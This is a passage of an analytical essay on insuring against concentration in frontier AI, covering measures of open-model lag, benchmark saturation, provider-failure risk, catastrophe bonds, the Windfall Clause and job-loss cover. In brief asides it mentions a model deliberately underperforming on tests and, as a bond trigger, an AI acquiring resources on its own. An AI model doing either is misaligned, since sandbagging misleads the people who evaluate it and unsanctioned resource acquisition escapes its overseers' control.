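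That count was about to fall. A developer's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it became downloadable on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Ergo would drop out of a six-month window after about 9 December, barely a week after its release, unless Amazon had a better model. An insurer might then owe money simply because time had passed. Averaging the lag over a longer period reduces this problem. Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated the lag for each day in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and their four-month figure is the average since January.

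### Why the estimates of the open gap differ

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI study of October 2026, found a longer gap than Raschka's three months. One reason is timing, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet downloadable and Barry's best open model was GLM-5.3. The subject of the tests probably matters more, because Barry tested only cybersecurity while Raschka used a general index. Epoch's own general estimate, the four months that Edwards and Emberson found, is much closer to Raschka's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

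Even within cybersecurity, the gap between open-weight and frontier models depends on the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July. According to The Decoder, the same open model was about four months behind on short tasks and about seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. Mozilla instead compared the length of the tasks models can complete, using data from the research nonprofit METR, and got 4.4 months.

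| Estimate | What the tests covered | Open gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | July 2026 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
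| Raschka | General ability | 3 months | December 2026 |

The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. The parties' choice of tests could therefore have decided whether a contract that paid when the gap exceeded six months paid out in 2026. A government worried about its security might reasonably choose cybersecurity tests, while a fund concerned with incomes would want tests of ordinary paid work.

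### What goes wrong over several years

Once several developers score close to 100 per cent on a benchmark, their scores no longer show how far apart they are. The number of developers within a few points of the leader rises and the measured lead shrinks, even if the leader is pulling away. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems on which the best model had scored about 5 per cent in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A buyer with a five-year contract based on that tier would have lost its protection in little more than a year.

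Replacing an easy test with a hard one creates the reverse problem for older models, which all score near zero. SemiAnalysis argues that every benchmark belongs to an era, and that no fixed set can measure all models over time. Its own comparison sets the best result of each era to 100 and scales the other models' scores to match. This allows developers to be compared at one moment, but it hides how far the whole field has advanced, which we need to know to calculate a lag in months.

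Index providers therefore revise their tests, and the revisions can change whether a contract pays. Artificial Analysis used version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index in June 2026, version 4.3 in September and version 5.0.1 in November. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 in September. Under version 4.1, the open model GLM-5.2 was nine points behind the leader. By 1 September, according to Mozilla's figures, the best open model was three points behind, but in November the gap was 18 points. A contract that paid when this gap exceeded ten points would have paid in November. Tom's Hardware attributes the wider gap partly to progress by Western labs and partly to new tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for hallucination, the tendency to invent facts. The insurer would have objected to paying for the part of the gap that came from the new tests.

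The best models may also not be public. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to selected organisations that defend software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model had similarly strong abilities. A trigger that counted only generally available models would have left out Mythos Preview for those five months. Raschka likewise cautions that labs may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

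Private models affect the result in different ways depending on who has them. If the leader holds back its best model, its true lead is larger than the measured one, and the buyer may go unpaid. If the developer in second place does so, the insurer may pay for a lead that does not exist. The first case is more worrying for a buyer who fears an entrenched concentration of power, since a developer that uses AI to speed up its own research could gain a decisive lead before it releases anything. (A developer could also make a model do badly on a test on purpose, which is a matter of manipulation.)

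### Possible repairs

Statistical offices face a similar problem when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. They run the old and new versions side by side for a while, then link them. Suppose two models score 60 and 50 on the old version of a capability index, and 50 and 30 on the new one. The conversion is then:

old score = 35 + 0.5 × new score

A later model that scores 62 on the new version counts as 66 on the old scale, and a gap of 18 points on the new version counts as nine on the old. A real conversion would use many models. It would correct for a change of scale, but it could not settle whether an index should measure hallucination. The contract should therefore name the abilities it covers and let the calculation agent replace outdated tests only with tests of the same abilities.

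The Epoch Capabilities Index takes chaining further. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which models the score p that a model gets on a benchmark as:

p = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, researchers can estimate C, D and α together and add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale. But new results can change the estimates for old models, so the parties would have to agree whether the first published figure is final.

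OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a measure that depends less on exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing developers by how well their models predict text they have not seen. The measure is log-perplexity, where lower is better:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens (the pieces that software splits the text into), and p is the probability the model assigned to each token based on the tokens before it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. At a score of about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve mathematics problems that had been open for years.

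Microsoft then published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the two scores could be compared directly only because Microsoft splits text into tokens the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's sample. Labs that split text differently could report bits per byte instead, but they would still need a shared sample that nobody had trained on.

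A more serious objection to using log-perplexity as the only measure is that it covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but omits the later training that makes models good at reasoning. OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. If one developer had found the reasoning methods of those years and kept them secret, its perplexity would not have shown its lead.

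Confidential testing could help with unreleased models. Government institutes already have the expertise. The UK's AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023, and CAISI, its US counterpart, tests Chinese models too. An institute could test each lab's best internal model on private questions and tell the calculation agent only how many developers were within the window. The parties would have to set the threshold using the same private tests, since a figure based on public benchmarks could be far too low. They would also need a rule for labs that refused testing. Using a lab's best public model instead would allow the count to continue, but it would again leave out that lab's unreleased models.

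### Which companies count

A count of developers needs a legal definition of a developer. In sample wording for regulators, Ball and Ramakrishnan define a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They prefer to regulate companies rather than models because companies at the frontier, and their budgets, change more slowly than the technology.

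An insurance contract could borrow part of this, but it should leave out planned spending, which a company can announce and then cancel. Even a test of past spending would exclude a developer that reached the frontier cheaply, making the industry look more concentrated than it is. The contract needs a spending test less than a regulator does, because requiring a high score already excludes small companies that pose no challenge to the leader.

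Ball and Ramakrishnan's rules for related companies are more useful. A regulated developer might divide its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to treat such companies as one, including the common-control tests of banking law and the "integrated enterprise" test of labour law. Under a contract with similar rules, two labs with the same controlling owner would count as one developer, even if they had separate names and released separate models.

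Counting developers by control also works for joint ventures. If two leading developers move all their frontier training into a shared company, the count should fall by one, because they now build one system between them. If both also continue to train their own models, they should still count as two developers, and the venture should not count as a third.

It is harder to decide whether an investor and the developer it funds should count as one developer or two. Microsoft invests in OpenAI and partners with it, but also trains its own models. Under a control test, they count as two developers unless Microsoft's rights let it direct what OpenAI trains or releases. That test suits a buyer who wants to know how many organisations can build frontier systems. A buyer worried about who collects the profits might prefer to count large shareholders and the companies they invest in as one group,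 in which case the contract must state how large a stake has to be for them to be grouped.

A developer whose models derive from another lab's work may be unable to keep up without the leader. One way to derive a model is distillation, which means training it on another model's outputs. thezvi judges in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot distilled that model partly from Claude, though this explains only part of its quality. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation accounts for their progress. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months if such measures work. A count of developers within six months of the leader might then drop suddenly if it had included Moonshot and its Chinese rivals.

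Excluding every distilled model would be impractical, since outsiders can rarely prove how much a developer copied, and AI-written text is now common in training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar puzzle about a new design that an existing model helped to discover. A contract could count a company as a separate developer only if it trained its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from scratch, rather than adjusting another lab's. Such a company would count even if some of its training data came from a competitor's model.

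## The insurers' view: pay when a shared AI provider fails

Insurers start with the businesses that use frontier models, because those businesses file the claims, whereas the first two views start with the companies that build the models. On this third view, insurance should pay when a model that many customers share breaks down, is hacked or leaves the market. Insurers would use concentration to set prices and limits, because it determines how many claims arrive together, but they would pay only after such an incident.

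According to the newsletter *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company. But a fault in a widely used model could bring thousands of claims at once, and insurers have no good way to price that risk.

### How concentration adds to an insurer's risk

Suppose an insurer covers N businesses, each of which loses L if its AI provider fails. Provider i serves a share sᵢ of them, written as a fraction, and every provider has the same probability p of failing in a given year, independently of the others. Then:

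Expected loss = N × L × p

Standard deviation = N × L × √(p(1 − p) × Σsᵢ²)

The standard deviation shows how far a year's losses typically stray from the average. The last term, the sum of the squared shares, is the HHI on a scale of 0 to 1. Concentration therefore has no effect on the expected loss, but the spread of losses grows with the square root of the HHI. With 10,000 businesses, a loss of $100,000 each and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the results are:

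| Providers' shares | HHI | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Loss if the largest provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every business has its own provider | 1 | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent | 3,000 | $10 million | $54 million | $400 million |
| 70, 20 and 10 per cent | 5,400 | $10 million | $73 million | $700 million |
| One provider | 10,000 | $10 million | $99 million | $1 billion |

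In the first row, an insurer with a few million dollars in reserve above its expected claims would be fairly safe. In the last row, it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $1 billion in the other. The insurer can use the HHI to decide how much capital to hold and the largest share to decide where to set its limit. The case for using the HHI is stronger here than under the first two views, because squaring the shares follows from the arithmetic of the losses.

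The example assumes that every customer of a failed provider suffers the full loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives two reasons why fewer might. Providers run several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI applications keep a backup with another provider. But some failures, such as poisoned training data or a flaw in a protocol that nearly everyone uses, could hit all the providers together even if the HHI is low.

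A backup vendor helps only if it is independent. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that buying from several vendors does not spread the risk if they all run on the same underlying model. The paper applies this to insurers themselves, which increasingly use such models to read claim documents. An outage could then both cause a wave of claims and delay their payment. Parametric cover has an advantage here because nobody needs to read a claim file before paying.

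Insurers often do not know their own shares sᵢ. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, explains that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but cannot easily show what for. An outage that stopped one bank's payments would barely affect another bank that uses the model to draft emails. Questionnaires help, but the answers go out of date quickly. The think tank CSIS identifies the same lack of information in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. An insurer might have to estimate its own customers' dependence from market-wide shares.

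The probability p is no easier to find. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) models outages at cloud companies, a more familiar risk, and finds that a portfolio can look diversified in ordinary years but still be highly vulnerable to one shared failure. Reliable data on large outages are so scarce that the study treats its failure probabilities as assumptions for a stress test, and frontier models have an even shorter history than cloud services.

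### Which tests of insurability a provider failure fails

Leung and colleagues had three people code each of the 1,430 combinations of 55 threats and 26 insurance products. Insurers publicly offered cover in 243 combinations, excluded it in 91 and left the matter unclear in 127. They had no public position on the other 969. These counts rely partly on marketing material, so they probably overstate the cover that customers could claim.

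Leung and colleagues then judged the threats against six criteria for an insurable risk, which they condensed from a list that Berliner published in 1982. Provider concentration clearly meets two of them:

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Met | Customers do not choose when a model fails |
| Insurers can estimate probability and severity | Partly met | Providers publish incident reports, but there are few to learn from |
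| Losses are independent | Not met | Every customer of the failed model suffers at once |
| The maximum loss has a limit | Not met | The number of customers is large and growing |
| Buyers can afford the premium | Not met | Cover for the worst case would cost more than they would pay |
| The insured party does not cause the loss | Met | Customers do not control the provider |

A parametric contract would change part of this table. The insurer's maximum loss on each contract is the agreed sum, however many customers the provider has. The contract is also more affordable, because a business can buy $1 million of cover instead of an open-ended promise. But no wording can make the losses independent when customers share a provider, so the insurer must either hold enough capital to pay everyone at once or pass the risk to somebody who does.

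Leung and colleagues compare six ways of doing so, listed here in the order in which they expect them to develop:

| Arrangement | What would release the money | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnities from the AI provider | A claim under the provider's terms | Providers will not accept open-ended liability |
| Customers spreading work across providers | An outage report, a breach of the service agreement or a failed backup test | The second provider needs real spare capacity |
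| A captive or mutual | Members' claims for listed kinds of AI incident | Members need similar risks |
| A reinsurance pool | Total claims from an incident at a named provider | It is hard to define who belongs |
| A catastrophe bond | An outage, a rollback to an older model, a suspension or a level of claims | Investors and insurers have no accepted trigger |
| A government backstop | Official certification and insured losses above a threshold | It is politically difficult and has the highest moral hazard |

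None of these arrangements pays out based on market share. Even for catastrophe bonds, where a published number would be most useful, the candidate triggers are all incidents. Leung and colleagues warn that even an outage or rollback may not closely match insured losses. This objection is stronger for market share, which can rise for years without causing a claim.

### A test case from June 2026

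On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the government's concern as a possible way around the model's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order was issued.

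A contract triggered by a provider outage would have paid nothing, because Anthropic's other models stayed available, while one triggered by the loss of a named model would have paid in full. Neither result seems right. Customers lost something, but Laux and colleagues note that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it.

A formula could bring the payout closer to the loss:

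Payout = daily sum × model's share of use before the incident × days beyond a waiting period

Suppose the daily sum is $10 million and the waiting period, which gives customers time to switch to a backup, is two days. A 19-day suspension of a model with 40 per cent of all use would pay $68 million, while the same suspension of a new model with 1 per cent would pay $1.7 million. The incident triggers the payout, and the model's share of use helps set the amount. An error in the share would therefore change the payout in proportion, whereas under the first two views a small error could decide whether the buyer got everything or nothing.

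The parties would also have to agree on whether a government order counts as a failure. An insurer might want to exclude such orders, since a government could suspend several providers on the same day. A foreign business might consider them the main risk.

### Mapping who depends on whom

An insurer that wants to set limits needs to know which companies share a supplier. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out from public documents. They began with 36 developers of general-purpose models and searched Google for each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to read each of more than 13,000 documents twice and extract the relationships between organisations.

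After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, the researchers were left with 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct in every respect they tested, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the sources for the other four.

Cen and colleagues calculate an HHI of 0.036 on a scale of 0 to 1 (360 on the usual 10,000-point scale) for the AI model links between companies. About 28 companies with equal shares would produce the same figure. Yet Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic stand out in the network as a whole, and few people would say that AI models have 28 leading suppliers.

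One explanation is that the calculation includes 1,204 companies, many of them customers or partners. The best-connected tenth have about 85 per cent of the relationships, but that tenth is still about 120 companies.

The way of counting also keeps the index low. Every relationship has two ends, so if the shares add up to 100 per cent, half of the total belongs to the companies at the other end. If a developer had 1,000 customers, none of which had any other supplier, its share would be 50 per cent and each customer's would be 0.05 per cent. The HHI would be about 2,500, the same as for a market with four equal companies, even though the developer had a complete monopoly.

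Cen and colleagues count relationships rather than revenue, so an investment of several billion dollars has the same weight as a small partnership. They count each type of relationship between two companies once for every month in which documents report it, which favours companies that are often in the news. They expect shares based on revenue to show more concentration.

Whether concentration is rising or falling depends on the measure. Between December 2022 and June 2026, the share of the best-connected tenth of companies trended upwards, and Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. But the effective number of companies also rose, so the HHI fell. This can happen when many small companies join a network while the largest ones remain busy. Over that period, a contract based on the top tenth's share would have moved closer to a payout, while one based on the HHI would have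 moved further from it.

The data are more useful to an insurer for tracing connections between AI companies and their customers. They show, for instance, that ByteDance had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. An insurer that treated Microsoft and OpenAI as separate suppliers would have missed that connection.

### Catastrophe bonds and their price

A January 2026 proposal in AI Frontiers would pass the risk of AI disasters to investors. It discusses three possible triggers for a payout. Waiting for a court to award damages would match the payout closely to the harm, but victims could wait years for their money. A parametric trigger, such as an AI gaining access on its own to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the parties would have to decide in advance which events reliably indicate a catastrophe. Paying when AI-related losses across the industry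 pass a threshold would avoid disputes about which developer was at fault, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

AI Frontiers also suggests combining a measured event, which would move the money into escrow, with a court ruling, which would release it. No court would rule on whether an industry had become too concentrated, but a payout for concentration could still use two steps. The money could move into escrow when a developer's share crossed the threshold and go to the buyer only if the share stayed above it for a year.

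The proposal calculates the price as follows:

Annual cost = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, and premiums were 10% to 14% of cover, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers calls $10 million plausible because developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. That spending suggests they could afford the premium, but not that they would buy the cover.

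The 2 per cent is a guess, and AI Frontiers says the true probability is highly uncertain. Everything else depends on it:

| Expected loss per year | Annual cost | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5–7% | $714 million–$1 billion |
| 2% | 10–14% | $357–500 million |
| 4% | 20–28% | $179–250 million |
| 10% | 50–70% | $71–100 million |

The multiple looks optimistic too. Investors would earn five to seven times their expected loss, slightly less than the seven and a half times they earned on the Disneyland bond, even though that bond covered a much better understood risk.

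Bonds worth $500 million would be small next to the losses that insurers fear. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports a scenario from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses, of which the bonds would cover 0.5%. Critics note that AIUC, the company behind the scenario, sells AI insurance and would gain from wider alarm, but the bonds would be too small even if the scenario overstated the losses tenfold.

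A further problem for investors is that an AI disaster would probably bring down AI companies' shares, so they would lose on the bond just as their other holdings fell. They like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this costs money, and they would presumably ask for a higher coupon to cover it.

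A bond triggered by concentration might be easier to sell to shareholders of the leading developer than one triggered by an AI disaster. If one developer pulls far ahead, its shares should rise, and that gain could offset a shareholder's loss on the bond. Such a shareholder might accept a lower coupon than an investor who specializes in hurricane bonds. The hedge would fail for someone who owned shares in the developers that fell behind, and a fund that holds the whole industry might gain or lose.

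The collateral would also carry over. Because investors pay in at the start, the buyer would not have to collect from a developer that has become powerful enough to refuse. The proposal's index of safety practices, under which safer developers pay less, would be of little use because a developer can have excellent safety practices and still dominate the industry.

There are investors for bonds that cover AI infrastructure. In *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*, Singh reports that insurers are considering bonds with up to $1 billion of cover for a single AI data centre or a group of them. But these bonds would mainly cover earthquakes, hurricanes and similar disasters, which investors already know how to price.

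### Who could pay for larger losses

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The biggest developers want billions in coverage. Anthropic warns in its IPO registration statement, quoted in The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

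In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers against catastrophes. Insurance can make people careless, but an insurer can also inspect its customers, charge riskier ones more and pay for safety research. Trout thinks these measures could outweigh the carelessness for frontier AI. Since such a mutual is unlikely to form unaided, the law would have to require developers to buy the cover, and would bar each from using an insurer it had set up only for itself.

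Developers that insure each other through a mutual can press each other to be safer, which benefits the public. That influence is much less welcome when the insured risk is concentration, because the developers would then be pressing each other not to grow, as members of a cartel do.

The developers could also owe money without buying insurance. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) sets out the kind of scheme that Oxford Law Blogs described. If one firm cannot pay all it owes, the other firms cover the rest in proportion to how risky each of them is.

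Compute is one of the suggested measures of riskiness. Suppose it alone determined each lab's share, and the smallest of the five US labs in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 caused $10 billion more damage than it could pay for. OpenAI would owe about $3.2 billion, Google DeepMind $2.9 billion, Anthropic $2.2 billion and Meta $1.8 billion. If the largest lab caused the damage, the four smaller labs would have to cover the full $10 billion. The scheme therefore becomes weaker as the industry concentrates, because fewer and smaller firms are left to pay for damage caused by the firm that could do the most.

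Friedman's main safeguard against carelessness is to make the responsible firm spend all its own money first, as an insolvent insurer must before a state guaranty fund steps in. But bankruptcy could end useful safety work or pass the firm's assets to less careful owners, so Friedman also considers a fixed dollar threshold, and loans that the firm would later repay. Each firm would have a reason to watch the others, since it might have to pay for their mistakes.

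The data is the most valuable part of this scheme for a contract on concentration. A legal levy based on compute would require every large developer to report its compute under common rules. A calculation agent could then calculate each developer's share from these figures instead of relying on outside estimates.

Governments are the last resort. Rosanes writes that after the attacks of September 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments provided backstops. Some in the industry have asked the US government for a similar backstop for AI liability. Leung and colleagues expect it to come last, because no AI incident has yet been bad enough to make governments provide one. A backstop makes less sense for a concentration contract bought by a state, because a state that guaranteed its own policy would be insuring itself. The guarantee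 would have to come from other countries.

### Is a trend random enough to insure?

Nobody knows when a provider will fail, but anyone can watch a market share approach a threshold. If OpenAI's compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, its share would follow this path:

Share after t years = 10.9% × (4/3)ᵗ

It would pass 20 per cent after a little over two years, well before a three-year contract ended.

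A foreseeable event can still be insured if its timing is uncertain. Life insurers know that every customer will die, but not when. Timing is also very uncertain in frontier AI, where a lab might lose its funding or a government might restrict its chips. But a likely payout makes the cover expensive. If the parties put the chance of a payout at 10 per cent a year, the AI Frontiers formula gives an annual cost of 50 to 70 per cent of the cover, so within two years the buyer would have paid at least as much as it could ever collect. Investors would probably accept a smaller multiple for a likelier loss, but the contract works best when the trigger is far from what the parties expect to happen.

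Swiss Re's Vita Capital bond set its trigger 30 per cent above the expected level of deaths. A concentration contract could likewise include a forecast and pay only when the share exceeded the forecast by 30 per cent. On the path above, OpenAI's expected share after two years would be 19.4 per cent, so the trigger would be 25.2 per cent.

The buyer would then have no protection against the expected rise, even if that rise did most of the harm, and would have to prepare for it through saving or taxation. Who writes the forecast also matters, because a forecast a few percentage points too high could make the cover worthless.

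A contract could also insure against sudden jumps in concentration, paying when the HHI rises by more than 500 points within a quarter and ignoring slower changes. In the market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, suppose the largest developer collapses and its customers move to the other three in proportion to their size. The shares become 50, 33 and 17 per cent, and the HHI rises from 3,000 to about 3,900. Such a contract would give insurers the datable event they prefer while still measuring market structure, which matters in the other views. But a merger can cause the same jump, and developers decide when to merge, so an insurer would probably cover collapses and exclude mergers.

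## The fourth view: pay on economic consequences

Suppose competition among twenty developers of equal size makes AI cheap enough to replace a third of a country's office workers. The HHI would be only 500 and every provider would be running normally, so none of the contracts discussed so far would pay. Now suppose that one developer has the whole market, but its services are cheap and most people keep their jobs. A contract based on market share would pay the full amount to a buyer who had lost very little.

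On the fourth view, the insurance should pay when people lose income, jobs or a fair share of what the economy produces, regardless of who develops AI. The other triggers depend on the assumptions that more compute leads to better models, better models to higher profits, and higher profits for a developer to lower incomes for everyone else. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and a contract that measures incomes or jobs depends on none of them. A government that has lost its income tax receipts because software replaced workers has the same budget shortfall whether the software came from one foreign company or ten.

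Four proposals take this approach. They are the Windfall Clause, a tax plan known as inequality insurance, a private policy called SingularityShield, and OpenAI's idea for safety nets that expand automatically:

| Proposal | Measure | Threshold | Who pays | Who receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | One firm's annual profit as a share of world output | 0.1% for small payments, 1% for large ones | The firm | A body that spends the money for humanity's benefit | Proposal for a voluntary pledge |
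| Inequality insurance | Incomes at the top compared with the middle | 36 times the median, in a 2011 version | High earners, through income tax | Other taxpayers | Proposal |
| SingularityShield | An index of AI risk by occupation, plus a layoff | Agreed in the policy | An insurer | The laid-off worker | Announced for the UK and US, with no insurer named |
| OpenAI's safety nets | AI's effect on wages and unemployment | No figure given | Government | Affected workers | "Early and exploratory" idea |

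### A share of enormous profits

A firm that signed the Windfall Clause would promise, long before it was rich enough to owe much, to give away part of any enormous profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, divide the firm's worldwide profit before tax by an estimate of world output from a body such as the World Bank. They then apply rates that work like income tax brackets:

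| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on the profit in that bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm whose profit equalled 2 per cent of world output would owe:

(0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.20 × 1%) = 0.209% of world output, or about 10% of its profit

The amount owed rises smoothly, so the firm always keeps more when it earns more. The small early payments also help legally, because a firm that had paid for several years would find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. In insurance terms, the public gets cover without paying a premium, and the firm gets goodwill, easier recruitment and perhaps gentler treatment from governments.

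World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1 per cent is about $1.2 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made the largest profit of any technology company in 2025, about $132 billion after tax. That is 0.11 per cent of world output and would have to grow ninefold to reach the 1 per cent line. But it already exceeds the 0.1 per cent line of $120 billion, so under these rates Alphabet would owe at least $120 million. When O'Keefe and colleagues made the same comparison, the only firm above the 0.1 per cent line was the oil company Saudi Aramco, and Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06 per cent of world output.

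The weakness of a threshold for each firm shows up when there are two of them. If two firms each earned 0.9 per cent of world output, a contract that paid only above 1 per cent would give the public nothing, although their combined profit was well past the line. The brackets reduce this problem but do not solve it:

| | One firm with 1.8% | Two firms with 0.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| Combined profit | $2.16 trillion | $2.16 trillion |
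| Under a simple 1% trigger | The firm pays | Neither firm pays |
| Under the brackets | $203 billion | $19 billion |

The Windfall Clause collects ten times as much from a monopoly as from two equal firms with the same total profit, so it does depend on market structure. Yet people who had lost their jobs to AI would be no better off with two firms than with one. A contract based on the combined profits of all frontier developers would avoid this problem.

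### Taxes that rise with inequality

A government can also act as the insurer by collecting from people who gain from AI and cutting taxes for those who lose. In Project Syndicate's *The AI Age Requires Inequality Insurance* (2023), the law professor Ian Ayres and the economists Aaron Edlin and Robert Shiller propose tax rates for high earners that rise automatically once inequality passes a threshold. They compare regulating AI to building sea walls and their tax proposal to flood insurance, and governments provide both. They add that once the insurance is in force, legislators could eventually reduce taxes for most workers.

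In 2011 Ayres and Edlin proposed an earlier version with a specific threshold, an extra tax that would hold the after-tax income of the richest 1 per cent of Americans to 36 times the median household income. According to ABA Journal's *Law Profs*, the average member of that group made 12.5 times the median in 1980 and 36 times in 2006. The tax would limit inequality rather than wealth. Blackman (2011), in *Specifically, we propose an automatic extra tax*, quotes their point that billionaires could double their incomes without paying it if the median doubled too.

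Suppose the median is $80,000, which makes the limit $2.88 million. If the top group's average after-tax income reached $3.2 million, the extra tax would have to take an average of $320,000 from each member. If the median then rose to $90,000, the limit would be $3.24 million and nobody would owe the extra tax.

The statistics blog post *A tax on inequality* asks why Ayres and Edlin would freeze inequality at a level they seem to think is already too high. That is a fair question about tax policy, but insurance normally covers future damage. A payout threshold at or above the present level protects people against a further rise and leaves voters to decide separately what to do about existing inequality.

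Inequality also has a long statistical record, which helps in choosing a threshold. *The Rising-Tide Tax System*, a 2006 paper on tax rates that adjust to inequality, used US tax returns to model what would have happened if such a system had begun in 1979 or 1994. Nobody could run a comparable test on frontier developers' market shares.

Inequality insurance would do little for the countries most likely to want cover. If foreign developers took the profits and a country's own citizens became poorer together, inequality within that country might barely change. Even if it did rise, the people who gained most would live abroad, where the country could not tax them.

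### Payments for lost jobs

SingularityShield is the closest of the four to an ordinary parametric policy. According to Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?*, the start-up Singularity calculates an index of how far AI threatens each occupation, using company filings, earnings calls, official statistics and market signals. The policy pays if the index for the worker's occupation passes an agreed threshold and the worker is laid off. They then receive up to half of their net pay on each payday for three, six or twelve months. Someone who took home £3,000 a month and chose six months of cover would get up to £9,000.

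The policy needs both conditions because with only the index it would pay people who still had jobs, and with only the layoff it would be general unemployment cover. Using both means that workers do not have to prove AI took their particular job, and that anyone who collects has suffered a loss, as New York's general definition of insurance requires. But someone whose employer adopts AI early could be laid off before the index reaches the threshold and get nothing. Singularity also designs the index for a product it sells. It says it will work with insurers or reinsurers, such as those at Lloyd's, but it has not named one.

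OpenAI's proposal is for governments. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era* (2026) quotes the April policy document as suggesting more help for workers, possibly including unemployment benefits and training, once measures of AI's effect on wages and unemployment "exceed pre-defined thresholds". The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) adds that the extra benefits would begin automatically and phase out when conditions stabilised.

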